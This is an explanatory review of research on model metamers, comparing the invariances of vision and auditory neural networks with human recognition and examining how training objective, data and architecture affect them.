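| Answer | Click on one of 16 icons | Type one of 793 words |
| Expected from guessing | 6.25% | 0.13% |
| Networks | Ten, in two experiments | Two, in one experiment |
| Participants | 22 and 21 | 20 |

Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by 300 milliseconds of visual noise and then the icons, which included a bear, a clock, a knife and a truck. In the speech task, participants typed the word at the midpoint of the clip while the program suggested matching words from the list. Each participant encountered a given photograph or clip only once, either in its natural form or as a metamer, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the original.

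Participants did the tasks online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Feather and colleagues screened them with a short trial run and, for the speech task, a headphone check. They mixed in 16 very easy trials, such as one showing the bear icon itself, and excluded anyone who got more than one of these wrong. The online setting doesn't seem to have hurt performance. In earlier laboratory pilots with other examples, people correctly identified 88.8% of natural images and 86.3% of words in natural speech. The online participants did at least as well on images and about as well on speech.

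The first image experiment covered 36 stages across five networks, so each participant saw only about 11 images per stage. The 22 participants together gave roughly 240 answers per stage. If everyone were guessing, the recognition rate would typically be within a percentage point or two of 6.25%, so the experiment could distinguish guessing from a recognition rate of 12%, but not from one of 7%.

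### Results for standard-trained networks

The five networks in the first image experiment were AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and CORnet-S. Four of them, including the top-ranked network, were then in the top 11 on Brain-Score, a benchmark that mainly measures how well a network's activations predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Those four were therefore among the best available models of biological vision. The fifth ranked 59th.

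The second experiment tested five networks trained on larger collections of images. Two were versions of CLIP. Two were convolutional networks trained with a semi-supervised scheme designed for about a billion images, only some of which have reliable labels. The fifth was a large vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them.

For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from early stages, which resembled the photographs. Human recognition declined at later stages and was near chance at the latest ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks recognised their own metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. This was expected, because the researchers had excluded any metamer whose label didn't match, but it confirms that the late-stage metamers worked as intended. For each network, the gap between human and network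 recognition was statistically significant, and its size depended significantly on the stage.

Both auditory networks, CochCNN9 and CochResNet50, gave a similar result. People identified the words in metamers from early network stages much better than in those from late stages, which sounded like noise but which the networks still recognised. Both networks begin with a fixed model of the cochlea, so a human-like first stage did not prevent the later divergence.

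Near-chance accuracy doesn't rule out consistent errors. If everyone identified the cat metamers as dogs, accuracy would be very low even though the images clearly contained information about animals. Feather and colleagues therefore tabulated the wrong answers that 104 participants gave to metamers from AlexNet and ResNet50. They repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared the halves' errors. For the late stages, the errors agreed no better than if the answers had been shuffled, so people weren't systematically mistaking the metamers for something else.

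People agreed with AlexNet about fooling images somewhat more often than chance, so those images gave them at least a little useful information. The late-stage metamers seem to have given them even less. Feather told MIT News that these metamers lack interpretable features that a person could use to identify an object or a word (*Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, 2023).

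Late stages leave so much room for odd images because they reduce an image to far fewer numbers. The final stage of an ImageNet network, for example, reduces an image's 150,528 numbers to 1,000 category scores. Matching those scores imposes 1,000 conditions on the image, which typically leaves it free to vary in more than 149,000 directions. People also reduce a photograph to a single word, and countless different images would lead them to the same word, so this freedom alone doesn't make a network unlike a person. The difference lies in which changes to an image leave the response the same.

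The divergence extends beyond deep networks trained on photographs to HMAX, an older and much shallower vision model inspired by cells in the primate visual system. In an experiment with 20 participants, HMAX's late-stage metamers were about as hard to recognise as those of deep networks. Feather and colleagues also found near-chance recognition at the final stages of self-supervised networks, which learn without category labels.

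The standard-trained vision networks date from 2012 to 2022, so these results don't show how larger vision and multimodal models built since then would perform. The procedure can be applied to any stage of any network, as long as a computer can calculate how changes to the input affect that stage's activations.

### Whether imperfect matches could explain the result

Another NeurIPS reviewer had argued that the stimuli from 2019 weren't really metamers, because their activations sometimes had a correlation of only 0.9 with the original's, and matching seemed harder for deep layers. This objection is serious because a late-stage metamer might be unrecognisable only because the search failed to reproduce the activations that make a bear look like a bear. The experiment would then have revealed a weakness of the search, not an invariance of the network. The reviewer softened this criticism after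 the researchers replied that earlier papers hadn't reported how closely their images matched.

The 2023 results resolve most of the concern that people struggled to recognise the metamers because of how they were made. Feather and colleagues made metamers for 219 stages of vision networks, including networks with modified training or architecture. For 209 of these stages, the average Spearman correlation between the network's final-stage responses to the metamers and to the originals was above 0.99. The same was true of all 127 stages of auditory networks. The responses also matched well at the stage each metamer was made for. Differences in match quality explained at most a very small part of the variation in human recognition. Other versions of the search used to generate the metamers changed how they looked without making them easy to recognise.

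A correlation of 0.99 still leaves small differences between the activations. The network's later stages don't amplify these differences, since the measured activations generally don't drift apart again before the final stage. A brain-like system could conceivably read the same activations and amplify the differences, but it would need an extra mechanism and so would be a different model from the network under test.

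### Whether the search finds typical metamers

A stage's set of metamers always contains some recognisable images, since the original photograph matches its own activations perfectly. The percentage that people recognise therefore depends on which metamers a particular search finds. Gradient descent from noise won't necessarily sample the set evenly, because some regions may be much easier to reach than others.

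A lopsided search can't account for the basic discrepancy, because a network that shared the invariances of human recognition would have no unrecognisable metamers to find. In principle, a single well-matched metamer that people reliably fail to recognise is enough to show a difference.

Comparisons between networks are less secure. Suppose people recognise 40% of one network's metamers and 20% of another's. The first network may have fewer invariances that people lack, or the search may be more likely to find its recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect such a bias, but acknowledge they can't fully exclude it. It is plausible, because Fort and Whitaker found recognisable scenes by changing how the search for a CLIP match built up its images. A difference in recognisability is therefore most convincing when it is large and appears in several architectures.

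Asking people to choose from 16 categories also inflates the scores somewhat, because someone who can make out only a pair of wheels can rule out the bear, the cat and most of the other options. Moderately high scores are therefore weaker evidence that people recognised the images, while low scores count more heavily against a model because people failed even with this help.

### What a failure rules out

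The failures rule these networks out as complete accounts of how people recognise objects or words, but the brain may still contain something like the stages that failed. Feather and colleagues demonstrated this with Spectemp, a classical model of the auditory cortex. It passes a sound through a bank of filters that respond to particular patterns of frequency and time, then averages the power in each filter over the whole clip. People recognised speech metamers from the first two stages, but not from the averaging stage. Yet considerable evidence indicates that human hearing uses averages over time, for example to recognise sound textures. The brain may well compute these averages, but people must also use something else to recognise a word.

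A network that fails the metamer test can still be useful. One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that a model of perception can serve many purposes without matching human perception exactly. Some of the networks that failed were among the best at predicting brain responses. McDermott, the senior researcher on the project, told MIT News that the test should be part of a battery of tests.

A pass can be even harder to interpret. Like a system that copies its input, early stages of networks pass because they discard so little that their metamers look much like the originals. A pass is more informative when the metamer looks clearly different from the original, since the stage must then have discarded something that people don't need for recognition. To separate these cases, Feather and colleagues suggest that future experiments also ask people whether they can tell the metamer from the original.

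The test is also designed to find only differences that a network ignores and people notice. To find the reverse, researchers would need to start with human metamers, which gradient descent can't find without a full readout of the brain's activity. *MAME* (2025) describes a way to search for them using people's responses. The computer alters a reference image along several dimensions derived from the stages of a neural network, and adjusts the alterations according to how well participants can tell the images apart. The goal is to find images that people can't distinguish, which is a stricter criterion than giving them the same name.

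A NeurIPS reviewer imagined synthesising an image to match the activity in part of one person's brain and showing it to other people, and wasn't sure they would recognise it. If they didn't, unrecognisable metamers might be a normal by-product of learning to recognise things, rather than a flaw specific to artificial networks. Nobody can yet read out a brain completely enough to do this experiment, but researchers can do the equivalent with networks by giving one network's metamers to another.

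## Invariances peculiar to a single network

If learning to name objects forced a network to discard certain information, every network that learned the task would discard it. Networks would then recognise one another's metamers, however strange these looked to people. Feather and colleagues tested this with 29 vision networks and 17 auditory networks by giving each network's metamers to every other network that took the same kind of input.

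### Swapping metamers

The experiment reused the images and sounds that people had tried to recognise. Each network took a turn as the generator, the source of the metamers, while the others classified them. The networks chose from the same answers as people, except that the auditory ones also had a "null" label. The classifying networks' average accuracy at each stage of the generator could then be compared with human accuracy at that stage.

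ResNet50 offers the cleanest comparison because the set included a standard-trained version, three self-supervised versions and three adversarially trained ones. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard-trained version and did about as badly with those from the self-supervised versions. Like people, they recognised metamers from the adversarially trained versions more often. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers shuffled the generator-type labels on the results. Fewer than one in 10,000 shuffles produced as large a difference between the adversarially trained group and either of the others.

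Adversarial training also helped auditory metamers transfer to other networks, but metamers from the standard-trained CochResNet50 already transferred better than those from the standard-trained image network, ResNet50. Feather and colleagues suggest this may be because all their auditory networks begin with the same simulated cochlea, which could give them more shared invariances.

Across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of auditory networks, other networks' average accuracy at recognising a stage's metamers closely followed people's accuracy. Feather and colleagues propose using other networks to screen new models before recruiting any participants.

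The correlation doesn't show that networks and people recognise the same individual images or make the same mistakes. Nearly any observer will recognise early-stage metamers, which resemble the originals, and fail to recognise late-stage metamers, which often look like noise. Two observers with little else in common would therefore produce correlated averages across stages.

### What a failed transfer implies

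When a second network fails to recognise a metamer, it must be responding to some difference between the metamer and the original that the first network ignores. The second network can also name objects in photographs, so the task doesn't require ignoring that difference. McDermott described such invariances to MIT News as "model-specific", and the 2023 paper calls them idiosyncratic.

An invariance that many networks share may still be unnecessary, because they may have acquired it from similar designs or from the same photographs. Multiple networks sometimes gave the same label to a patterned fooling image because networks share some of their peculiarities. The encoding used to generate those images tends to produce regular patterns, whereas the metamer search does not.

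In the transfer experiment, other networks recognised a network's metamers more easily if that network had been adversarially trained. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of a network's private invariances. If it had only replaced them with different ones, the new metamers would have been just as hard for other networks to recognise as the old ones. However, a few of the classifying networks were themselves adversarially trained and may have been especially good at recognising such metamers. The average doesn't show how much they contributed to the improvement.

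### Many solutions to one task

Networks can differ this much because they are overparametrised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit their training data. AlexNet has about 61 million weights, or roughly 47 for each of its 1.3 million training photographs. Many different settings of these weights give the right answers on photographs, and training finds one of them. These settings can give different answers on images unlike any photograph, because the training data doesn't constrain the answers there.

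A network with only two weights can show how this happens. Suppose that every input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and that in natural inputs the two are always equal, much as neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. The network computes

w1·x1 + w2·x2

and has to return the value that x1 and x2 share. Any two weights that add up to 1 will do this perfectly.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. Because x1 and x2 are equal, both weights always change by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Suppose network A starts with the weights (0.2, 0.2) and ends with (0.5, 0.5), while network B starts with (1.6, −1.4) and ends with (2, −1). Both networks are now perfect on natural inputs, but the difference between each network's two weights is still what it happened to be at the start,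 0 for A and 3 for B.

Both networks return 2 for the natural input (2, 2). Network A also returns 2 for (−1, 5), which makes it a metamer of (2, 2) for that network. Network B returns −7 for (−1, 5), a disagreement that testing on natural inputs would never reveal.

If the networks also received a third number that varied freely in natural inputs and had no bearing on the answer, training would push its weight towards zero in both, because any other weight would cause errors. Both would learn to ignore it, so this invariance, unlike the first, would come from the task.

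Random starting weights also matter in real networks, which are far more complicated. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer et al., 2020) compared networks that differed only in those weights. It used dissimilarity matrices, which record how differently a stage responds to each pair of images, and found that these matrices can vary between networks even for natural images. Feather and colleagues call their results "loosely consistent" with this finding. The link is loose because two networks can have different dissimilarities but the same invariances. For example, doubling the activation of one unit changes how much a network's responses to two images differ, but creates no new invariances.

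### Matching several networks at once

If metamers are unrecognisable because of private invariances, an image that matches the original in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. In the two-weight example, a metamer of (2, 2) for both networks must satisfy 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 = 2 and 2·x1 − x2 = 2. The only solution is (2, 2). If the input also contains a third number that affects neither network's output, that number can still vary, so the combined metamer keeps the shared invariance and loses the private ones.

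Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made metamers for sets of three or four vision networks, using stages 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network. Their search works much like the one for a single network, but it adjusts the image for ten steps to match one network, then ten steps to match the next, and goes through the whole set 4,000 times.

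Two of the sets consisted of convolutional networks and two of vision transformers, with one standard-trained set and one robust set of each type. The robust networks were adversarially trained, except for one transformer, which was trained on images with noise, blur and other common kinds of damage. About 25 networks that were not used to make the metamers then classified them. The results for the late stage, 80% of the way through the network, were as follows.

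| Networks matched together | Appearance of the metamers | Recognition by other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | Recognisable, with some noise | High |
| Three robust convolutional networks | Clear, with a faint checkerboard pattern | High |
| Four transformers | Neither natural nor recognisable | Low |
| Four robust transformers | Natural | Low |

Other networks recognised 42% of late-stage metamers, averaged over all the sets, including single networks. Lukas and colleagues write that the figure had usually been below 20% in earlier experiments. They also made middle-stage metamers, using 80 images, for 100 random sets of two to ten networks that mixed standard-trained and robust ones. Other networks recognised 75% of these on average.

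Combining convolutional networks made metamers recognisable, which supports the idea that some invariances are peculiar to a single network. If all the networks had been invariant to the same things, matching four of them would have restricted the image no more than matching one. But combining networks does not reliably have this effect, since it failed with standard-trained transformers. These may share more invariances that other networks lack, or they may be harder for the search to match.

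The absolute percentages are harder to interpret. Early-stage metamers from all the sets were recognisable by eye, yet other networks identified only 48% of them on average, compared with 55% of middle-stage metamers. Many of the images contained leftover noise, and Lukas and colleagues point out that such small changes can cause a network to misclassify an image even when the object remains obvious to people. The classifying networks also came from a collection that included two untrained networks, which would have lowered the average slightly.

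Lukas and colleagues did not ask people to recognise these metamers. They relied on other networks' classifications, nine computer measures of image quality or similarity, and their own inspection. They justified using networks in place of people by citing the correlation that Feather and colleagues had found. This is risky because the metamers from their robust transformers looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them. People might well have recognised these images, in which case the networks' scores would have been misleading where architectures differ most.

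### Whether people have private invariances too

One person's brain might respond to a particular pattern of noise exactly as it does to a bear, while everyone else sees only noise. Such a pattern would be extremely unlikely to turn up by chance. People's agreement about photographs doesn't rule out invariances peculiar to one person, because networks also agree about photographs despite having invariances that other networks don't share.

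The NeurIPS reviewer's thought experiment suggested that if people also have private invariances, unrecognisable metamers may not set networks apart from people. Feather and colleagues mainly reply that several forms of adversarial training, and a change to how networks reduce the resolution of their activations, substantially reduced these invariances. A recognition system therefore doesn't need as many of them as standard-trained networks have.

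This is a good argument against the idea that the task makes all these invariances inevitable, but it is much weaker evidence about the brain. A brain could have private invariances that it doesn't need, just as a standard-trained network does. The changes also reduced the networks' private invariances without eliminating them, so every recognition system may have some.

Having fewer private invariances doesn't necessarily make a network's invariances more human-like. In the two-weight example, a small penalty on large weights would draw both networks towards (0.5, 0.5). Each would then recognise the other's metamers, but both would confuse (−1, 5) with (2, 2), which an observer who looked only at x1 could tell apart. Adversarial training did make metamers easier for people to recognise, but researchers had to test people to establish that.

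Even if people have private invariances, standard-trained networks wouldn't be good models of human recognition, because a model of one person would need to have that person's invariances, including the private ones. Recognition of late-stage metamers was near chance when averaged over about 20 participants, so few, if any, of them could have recognised most of the metamers. Private invariances would change the explanation of the failure, since the networks might differ from each person in much the same way that people differ from one another.

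### Searching for people's own metamers

Researchers can't yet synthesise one person's metamers and show them to others. *MAME* takes a step towards this by using people's responses to guide its search, with the directions of change taken from an adversarially trained ResNet50.

The researchers used Gram matrices to summarise the network's activations at an early, an intermediate and a late stage. For each pair of filters, a Gram matrix multiplies the two activations at every position and adds up the products. If one filter gives 1 and 2 at two positions and the other gives 3 and 0, the entry is 1×3 + 2×0 = 3. Swapping the two positions gives the same total, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. From the matrices for 1,000 photographs, the researchers extracted statistically independent patterns of variation and kept the three most important for each stage. They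 could then strengthen or weaken any of these patterns in a photograph.

Eight participants kept their eyes on a central point while images appeared away from it for 200 milliseconds each. They saw a photograph and an altered version in random order, then one of the two again, and said which one had been repeated. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration smaller, and a mistake made it larger. This procedure settles at the alteration size where the probability of two correct answers in a row is 0.5, so the probability of one correct answer is √0.5, or about 0.707. The researchers defined this size as the threshold. Each participant completed 1,350 trials over two days.

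Participants were least sensitive to alterations based on the network's early stage. At the threshold, these images differed more from the originals than images based on later stages did, as measured by contrast and three measures of image similarity. The researchers infer that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing does. Early stages do best on the metamer test, but that test detects the opposite kind of mismatch, in which people notice differences that the network ignores. The alterations here change the network's activations without people noticing. An early stage that retains almost everything can therefore do well on the metamer test and badly on this one.

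The eight participants had fairly similar thresholds along these directions. For each stage and each distance from the central point, the standard deviation between people was about 10–20% of the average threshold, and some of that variation must be measurement error.

That is still far from showing that people have no private invariances. All the participants were tested along the same few directions, and a private invariance could lie along any of the many thousands of others. The search also stayed close to each photograph, whereas networks' unrecognisable metamers are usually far from the originals. Finally, participants had to tell two images apart in peripheral vision, a different task from naming an object.

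The procedure can also work with other tasks, including category judgements. Researchers could change an image as much as possible while one participant still called it a bear, then ask other people what they saw. If the others consistently saw something else, that would be evidence of an invariance peculiar to that participant. If they also saw a bear, the result would apply only to the directions of change the researchers had searched.

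## How training objective, data and architecture shape the invariances

The two-weight network acquired private invariances because its training inputs did not fully determine its behaviour. In a real network, what training leaves undetermined depends on the objective (the quantity that training minimises), the data and the architecture. Researchers have changed each of these to see whether a network's invariances become more like people's.

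### When one cue is enough

Most image classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct category. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.00005 when p is 0.99995. Gradient descent pushes up the correct category's score in proportion to 1 − p, so a photograph that the network already labels correctly and confidently has almost no further effect on training.

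Jacobsen and colleagues consider cross-entropy a major cause of excessive invariance because it rewards any cue that is sufficient to identify the category and doesn't penalise a network for ignoring the others. For example, if every bear in the training set has a kind of fur that nothing else has, detecting the fur is enough to bring the loss for bears close to zero, whether or not the network also responds to the ears or the outline.

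An artificial task shows how much a classifier can ignore and still be accurate. The classifier has to tell whether points in 100 dimensions lie at a distance of 1 or 10 from a centre. The squared distance is the sum of the squares of all 100 coordinates, but 40 of them are typically enough, because their squares add up to about 0.4 for the near points and 40 for the far ones. A classifier that used only those 40 would make practically no mistakes on random points, but changing the other 60 could move a near point out to a distance of 10 without affecting the classifier's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network ignored up to 60% of the relevant dimensions and remained almost perfectly accurate. Their own network classified every point correctly, yet they could still move points from one group to the other without changing its predictions.

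### Swapping the content of an image

To see what an image classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that discards nothing until the end. Their invertible network uses only reversible steps to turn the numbers that make up an image into an equally long list of other numbers. The simplest such step splits the numbers into two halves, a and b, keeps a unchanged and replaces b with b + g(a). The function g can be as complicated as the designers like, because anyone who has a can calculate g(a) and subtract it to recover b.

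After many such steps, the network uses 1,000 of the resulting numbers as its scores for the ImageNet categories and does not use the rest, which the researchers call nuisance variables. This design reduces accuracy only slightly. The network mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet test photographs, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet50.

The researchers could now combine the scores from one image with the leftover numbers from another, run the network backwards and look at the resulting image. For example, suppose a toy network converts (x1, x2) into the score x1 + x2 and the leftover number x1 − x2, and suppose again that people see a bear whenever x1 is positive. The input (3, 1) is a bear, with a score of 4 and a leftover of 2. The input (−6, −1) is not a bear, and has a score of −7 and a leftover of −5. Running the network backwards from the bear's score, 4, and the other input's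 leftover, −5, gives (−0.5, 4.5). The network gives this input the same score as the bear, but people don't see a bear because x1 is negative.

The same thing happened with ImageNet photographs. The new image looked like the one that had supplied the leftover numbers, but all 1,000 of its scores matched those of the other image. Because the match is exact, the result can't be due to an imperfect search, which is how a reviewer explained the first model metamers. Jacobsen and colleagues got the same effect in ResNet152, which isn't invertible, by using gradient descent to match the scores approximately. Unlike metamers made from noise, these images generally show a recognisable object, though not the one in the image that the scores came from.

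The leftover numbers contained so much information about the category that a second classifier trained on them did better than the one that used the scores. The network had kept the information it needed to recognise the object, but its answer didn't depend on it.

### A loss that penalises ignored cues

Jacobsen and colleagues express their argument in terms of information. If ten digits are equally common, a label contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Suppose each training image has two cues, the shape of the digit and a single pixel whose position identifies the digit. Scores that depend only on the pixel already carry all 3.3 bits, so adding the shape can't increase their information about the label. An invertible network preserves all information about its input, so if the scores don't reflect the shape, the remaining outputs must.

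Their modified loss, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that learns to identify the category from the leftover numbers, while the main network learns to make that classifier do worse. If the main network succeeds completely, the leftover numbers contain no information about the category. An invertible network can't discard the shape, so the scores must now reflect it as well. This reasoning fails if the two sets of numbers reveal the category only in combination. The theorem assumes that this doesn't happen, and that the leftover numbers don't become more informative when someone alters the images. Under these conditions, the scores keep all the available information about the label even after one cue disappears.

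They tested the loss on handwritten digits with an added cue. In one version, the position of a single pixel identified the digit, and the test images lacked that pixel. In the other, each digit had its own kind of background texture, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. All the networks misclassified at most about 0.5% of the training images but a much larger share of the test images.

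| Network and loss | Errors without the pixel | Errors with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 74% | 88% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57% | 74% |
| Invertible network, modified loss | 35% | 60% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of about 90%. The paper's headline improvement of up to 38% compares the invertible network trained with the modified loss to the ResNet, which has a different architecture. In the invertible network alone, the modified loss reduced the error rate by 22 percentage points in the first test and 14 in the second. With this loss, swapping leftover numbers between ordinary digits changed a digit's style but no longer turned it into another digit.

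This is good evidence that the objective influences which cues a network ignores. But the improved network still misread more than a third of the digits when a single pixel was missing, and digits are much simpler than photographs. The new loss also depends on the second classifier being able to find any information that remains in the leftover numbers.

### Training without labels

If labelled categories were the main problem, networks that learn without them should have more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues tested four such self-supervised networks. SimCLR, MoCo V2 and BYOL used ResNet50, and IPCL used a modified AlexNet. Their training presents several altered versions of each image, such as different crops, and adjusts the network to respond to them similarly. For all but BYOL, it also makes responses to different images less similar.

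People's recognition of metamers declined towards chance at the late stages, both for self-supervised networks and for networks of the same architecture trained with labels. Some self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but people still recognised few of them, and the images looked little like the originals.

Feather and colleagues find this especially striking because self-supervised training explicitly teaches a network to be invariant to certain alterations, such as cropping. But it doesn't prevent the network from also ignoring other differences in images unlike those it trained on. The result rules out labels as the sole cause, but a broader version of Jacobsen and colleagues' argument still holds. A network can match two crops of a photograph using any cue that they share and other photographs lack, and training does little to make it use other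 cues.

Other researchers have included human judgements in the objective. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes training a teacher model to imitate such judgements, then using it to fine-tune large vision networks. The fine-tuned networks matched people better on many similarity tasks and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. But, as with the two-weight networks, agreement on natural inputs doesn't necessarily extend to noise-like ones.

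### Changing the training images

Networks often classify objects by texture where people would use shape. To reduce this bias, researchers train them on Stylized ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which objects keep their overall shapes but have the textures of paintings. A network can't use fur to recognise a bear in these images, so it has to rely more on the outline.

Feather and colleagues made metamers from a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained on such images. The 21 participants found them about as hard to recognise as metamers from the standard-trained versions, and there was no detectable difference between the two kinds of training in how recognition declined across stages. Texture bias therefore doesn't explain the discrepancy. A network that can't use one easy cue learns another, but it may still need only a few of the many cues people can use.

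Training on larger collections of photographs was not enough to solve the problem either. The late-stage metamers of CLIP and the other networks trained this way were also close to unrecognisable. Those networks differ from the smaller ones in architecture and objective as well as data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of more data.

Training on more data often helps networks recognise line drawings, silhouettes and other images unlike their training photographs, but this ability does not seem to come with more human-like invariances. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the recognisability of final-stage metamers and performance on two benchmarks of unusual or damaged images (−0.16 and −0.17).

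Some vision scientists think the problem is that training photographs are too clear. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* that standard networks were unusually sensitive to white noise, in which each pixel varies independently, and less impaired by noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together. Networks trained on noisy images matched people better and could predict, image by image, how much noise people would tolerate. In a 2026 review article, *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Jang proposes that human vision is robust because people often have to see in difficult conditions. Blur, for example, is common in everyday vision and may encourage reliance on overall shape instead of local texture. Jang also conjectures that learning about three-dimensional scenes and shapes would bring networks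 closer to people. In a conference poster, *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) consider which kinds of training give convolutional networks a human-like tolerance of blur, noise and bad conditions.

The ecological hypothesis mainly addresses networks' excessive sensitivity to changes such as blur, not the excessive invariance that metamers reveal. Training on blurred images might reduce both. However, if it worked only by making networks rely more on shape, the stylised-image results suggest that it would do little to reduce the excessive invariance.

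### Aliasing

Architecture can also create invariances, for example when a network reduces the resolution of its activations. Suppose that a row of pixels alternates between white and black:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

Keeping only every second value, starting with the first, gives 1, 1, 1, 1, the same as for an all-white row. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, the result is 0, 0, 0, 0, the same as for an all-black row. Subsampling has turned a fine pattern into a false coarse one, an error called aliasing. Under the sampling theorem, avoiding aliasing requires more than two samples per cycle of the finest pattern, and here there is only one.

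The usual remedy is a low-pass filter, which smooths out fine patterns before the resolution drops. For example, the filter can replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The alternating row then becomes 0.5 throughout, whether it starts with black or white, while a white row stays at 1. The two rows, which were metamers without the filter, now give different results.

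Without the filter in this example, the skipped values can be anything, so a search for metamers that starts from noise leaves them unchanged. The filter prevents this by making every pixel affect at least one of the remaining values. It also makes fine black and white stripes equivalent to uniform grey, but people share this invariance, since such stripes look grey from far enough away.

Many networks reduce resolution without filtering first. Feather and colleagues added low-pass filters to AlexNet to make LowpassAlexNet. They compared it with VOneAlexNet, whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. This stage uses fixed Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation, and random noise was added to its responses during training.

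LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet were about equally robust to adversarial examples, and both were more robust than standard AlexNet. They were also more resistant to fooling images and to feature adversaries, which are images altered slightly to produce the activations of a different image. However, 20 participants recognised many more metamers from LowpassAlexNet than from VOneAlexNet, a difference that the robustness tests did not reveal.

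The improvement was large at intermediate stages but small at the final ones. The other networks showed the same pattern, recognising LowpassAlexNet's intermediate-stage metamers more often than those of standard AlexNet or VOneAlexNet. Reducing aliasing therefore removes some of the private invariances from intermediate stages, but the last stages still add many others. The result fits the idea that biological vision also avoids aliasing.

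Replacing convolutional networks with transformers has not made late-stage metamers recognisable. Feather and colleagues' large vision transformer produced unrecognisable ones, as did the single networks of both types that Lukas and colleagues tested. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, which compared networks with people in another way, initially found a difference between transformers and convolutional networks, but it disappeared when only recent architectures were included. The study also had trouble separating the effect of training method from that of the amount of data, because the two were strongly correlated across its networks.

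### How the search changes the comparison

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, set out in 2023 to explain why earlier papers had reached conflicting conclusions about late stages. Some had found that these stages share no invariances with people, while others had produced images from them that looked quite meaningful. Nanda and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the way the papers generated their images. They used a search that minimises

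‖g(x) − g(t)‖ / ‖g(t)‖ + λR(x)

where t is the original image, x is the one the search is adjusting and g gives the network's activations. The first term is the mismatch that Feather and colleagues minimised. The second rewards or penalises some other property of the image, and the number λ sets how much it counts.

They compared three versions: one with no second term, one with a natural-image prior, and one that favoured images as different as possible from the original according to LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a trained network's activations.

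They scored each generated image by whether it looked more like the original or the random noise the search started from. This is easier than naming an object, because even a faint trace of the original could be enough. People answered in a smaller survey, but the full comparison used the image-similarity metric LPIPS. The table shows how often images generated from the second-to-last layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10 were closer to the original by this metric.

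| Network | No second term | Natural-looking images favoured | Different-looking images favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, adversarially trained | 83% | 86% | 1% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| InceptionV3, adversarially trained | 23% | 65% | 3% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| Four standard-trained networks | 0% | 21–27% | 0–1% |

A second term that favours natural-looking images makes standard-trained networks appear to share some invariances with people and shrinks the differences between architectures. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend leaving it out when comparing networks. Feather and colleagues had also left it out, and found that smoothness terms tended to make the activations match less well. The choice of starting noise and original images mattered much less.

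The last column is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues take it as evidence that even the best networks have many invariances that people lack. But LPIPS was used both to guide the search and to score the results, so the search may partly have exploited weaknesses in LPIPS. The human survey covered only images made without a second term. The examples in the paper look nothing like the originals, which supports the conclusion, but we can't infer from the near-zero scores how often people would agree.

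Even without a second term, LPIPS matched images from the adversarially trained VGG16 to the original only 4% of the time, compared with 39% for people in the survey. LPIPS and people ranked the CIFAR-10 networks in a similar order, so LPIPS seems more useful for comparing networks than for estimating how often people would match the images.

Nanda and colleagues also found that stronger hand-designed alterations to the training images, such as colour changes and blurring, did not make the invariances of standard-trained networks more human-like. Ordinary alterations did help some adversarially trained networks, particularly ResNet18. Combining SimCLR with both hand-designed and adversarial alterations gave the best scores early and midway through training, better than the best adversarially trained network that used labels. SimCLR's designers had considered the colour changes crucial for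 learning useful features, but removing them made little difference to these scores, so a change can improve accuracy without making a network's invariances more human-like.

The researchers conclude that a contrastive objective like SimCLR's, adversarial alterations, and residual connections (the shortcuts in a ResNet) all contribute to making a network's invariances more like human ones. The evidence for the shortcuts is the weakest. VGG16, which has no shortcuts, did badly on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of adversarial training. But on ImageNet, the adversarially trained VGG16 scored 56%, compared with 51% for ResNet50 and 42% for ResNet18, and the scores varied widely with the version of LPIPS. People matched over 90% of the images from all three networks. The effect of architecture evidently depends on the data and perhaps on other details of training.

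### Keeping information and modelling the image

None of these changes made late-stage metamers as recognisable as natural images, so the cause may be something the networks share. One hypothesis from Feather and colleagues is that brains separate variables such as word and voice instead of discarding either. For example, suppose two activations are w + v and w − v, where w represents the word and v the voice. Half their sum is w and half their difference is v, so each can be recovered regardless of the other. Two recordings of the same word in different voices therefore never produce the same pair of activations.

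A stage like this would have few unrecognisable metamers, because matching its activations would mean matching both the word and the voice. But the part of the system that names an object must also respond to everything that distinguishes that object for people. Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network kept all the information in an image, yet someone could still change the object without affecting the network's scores. They modified the loss to prevent this, and their partial success with digits lends the hypothesis some support.

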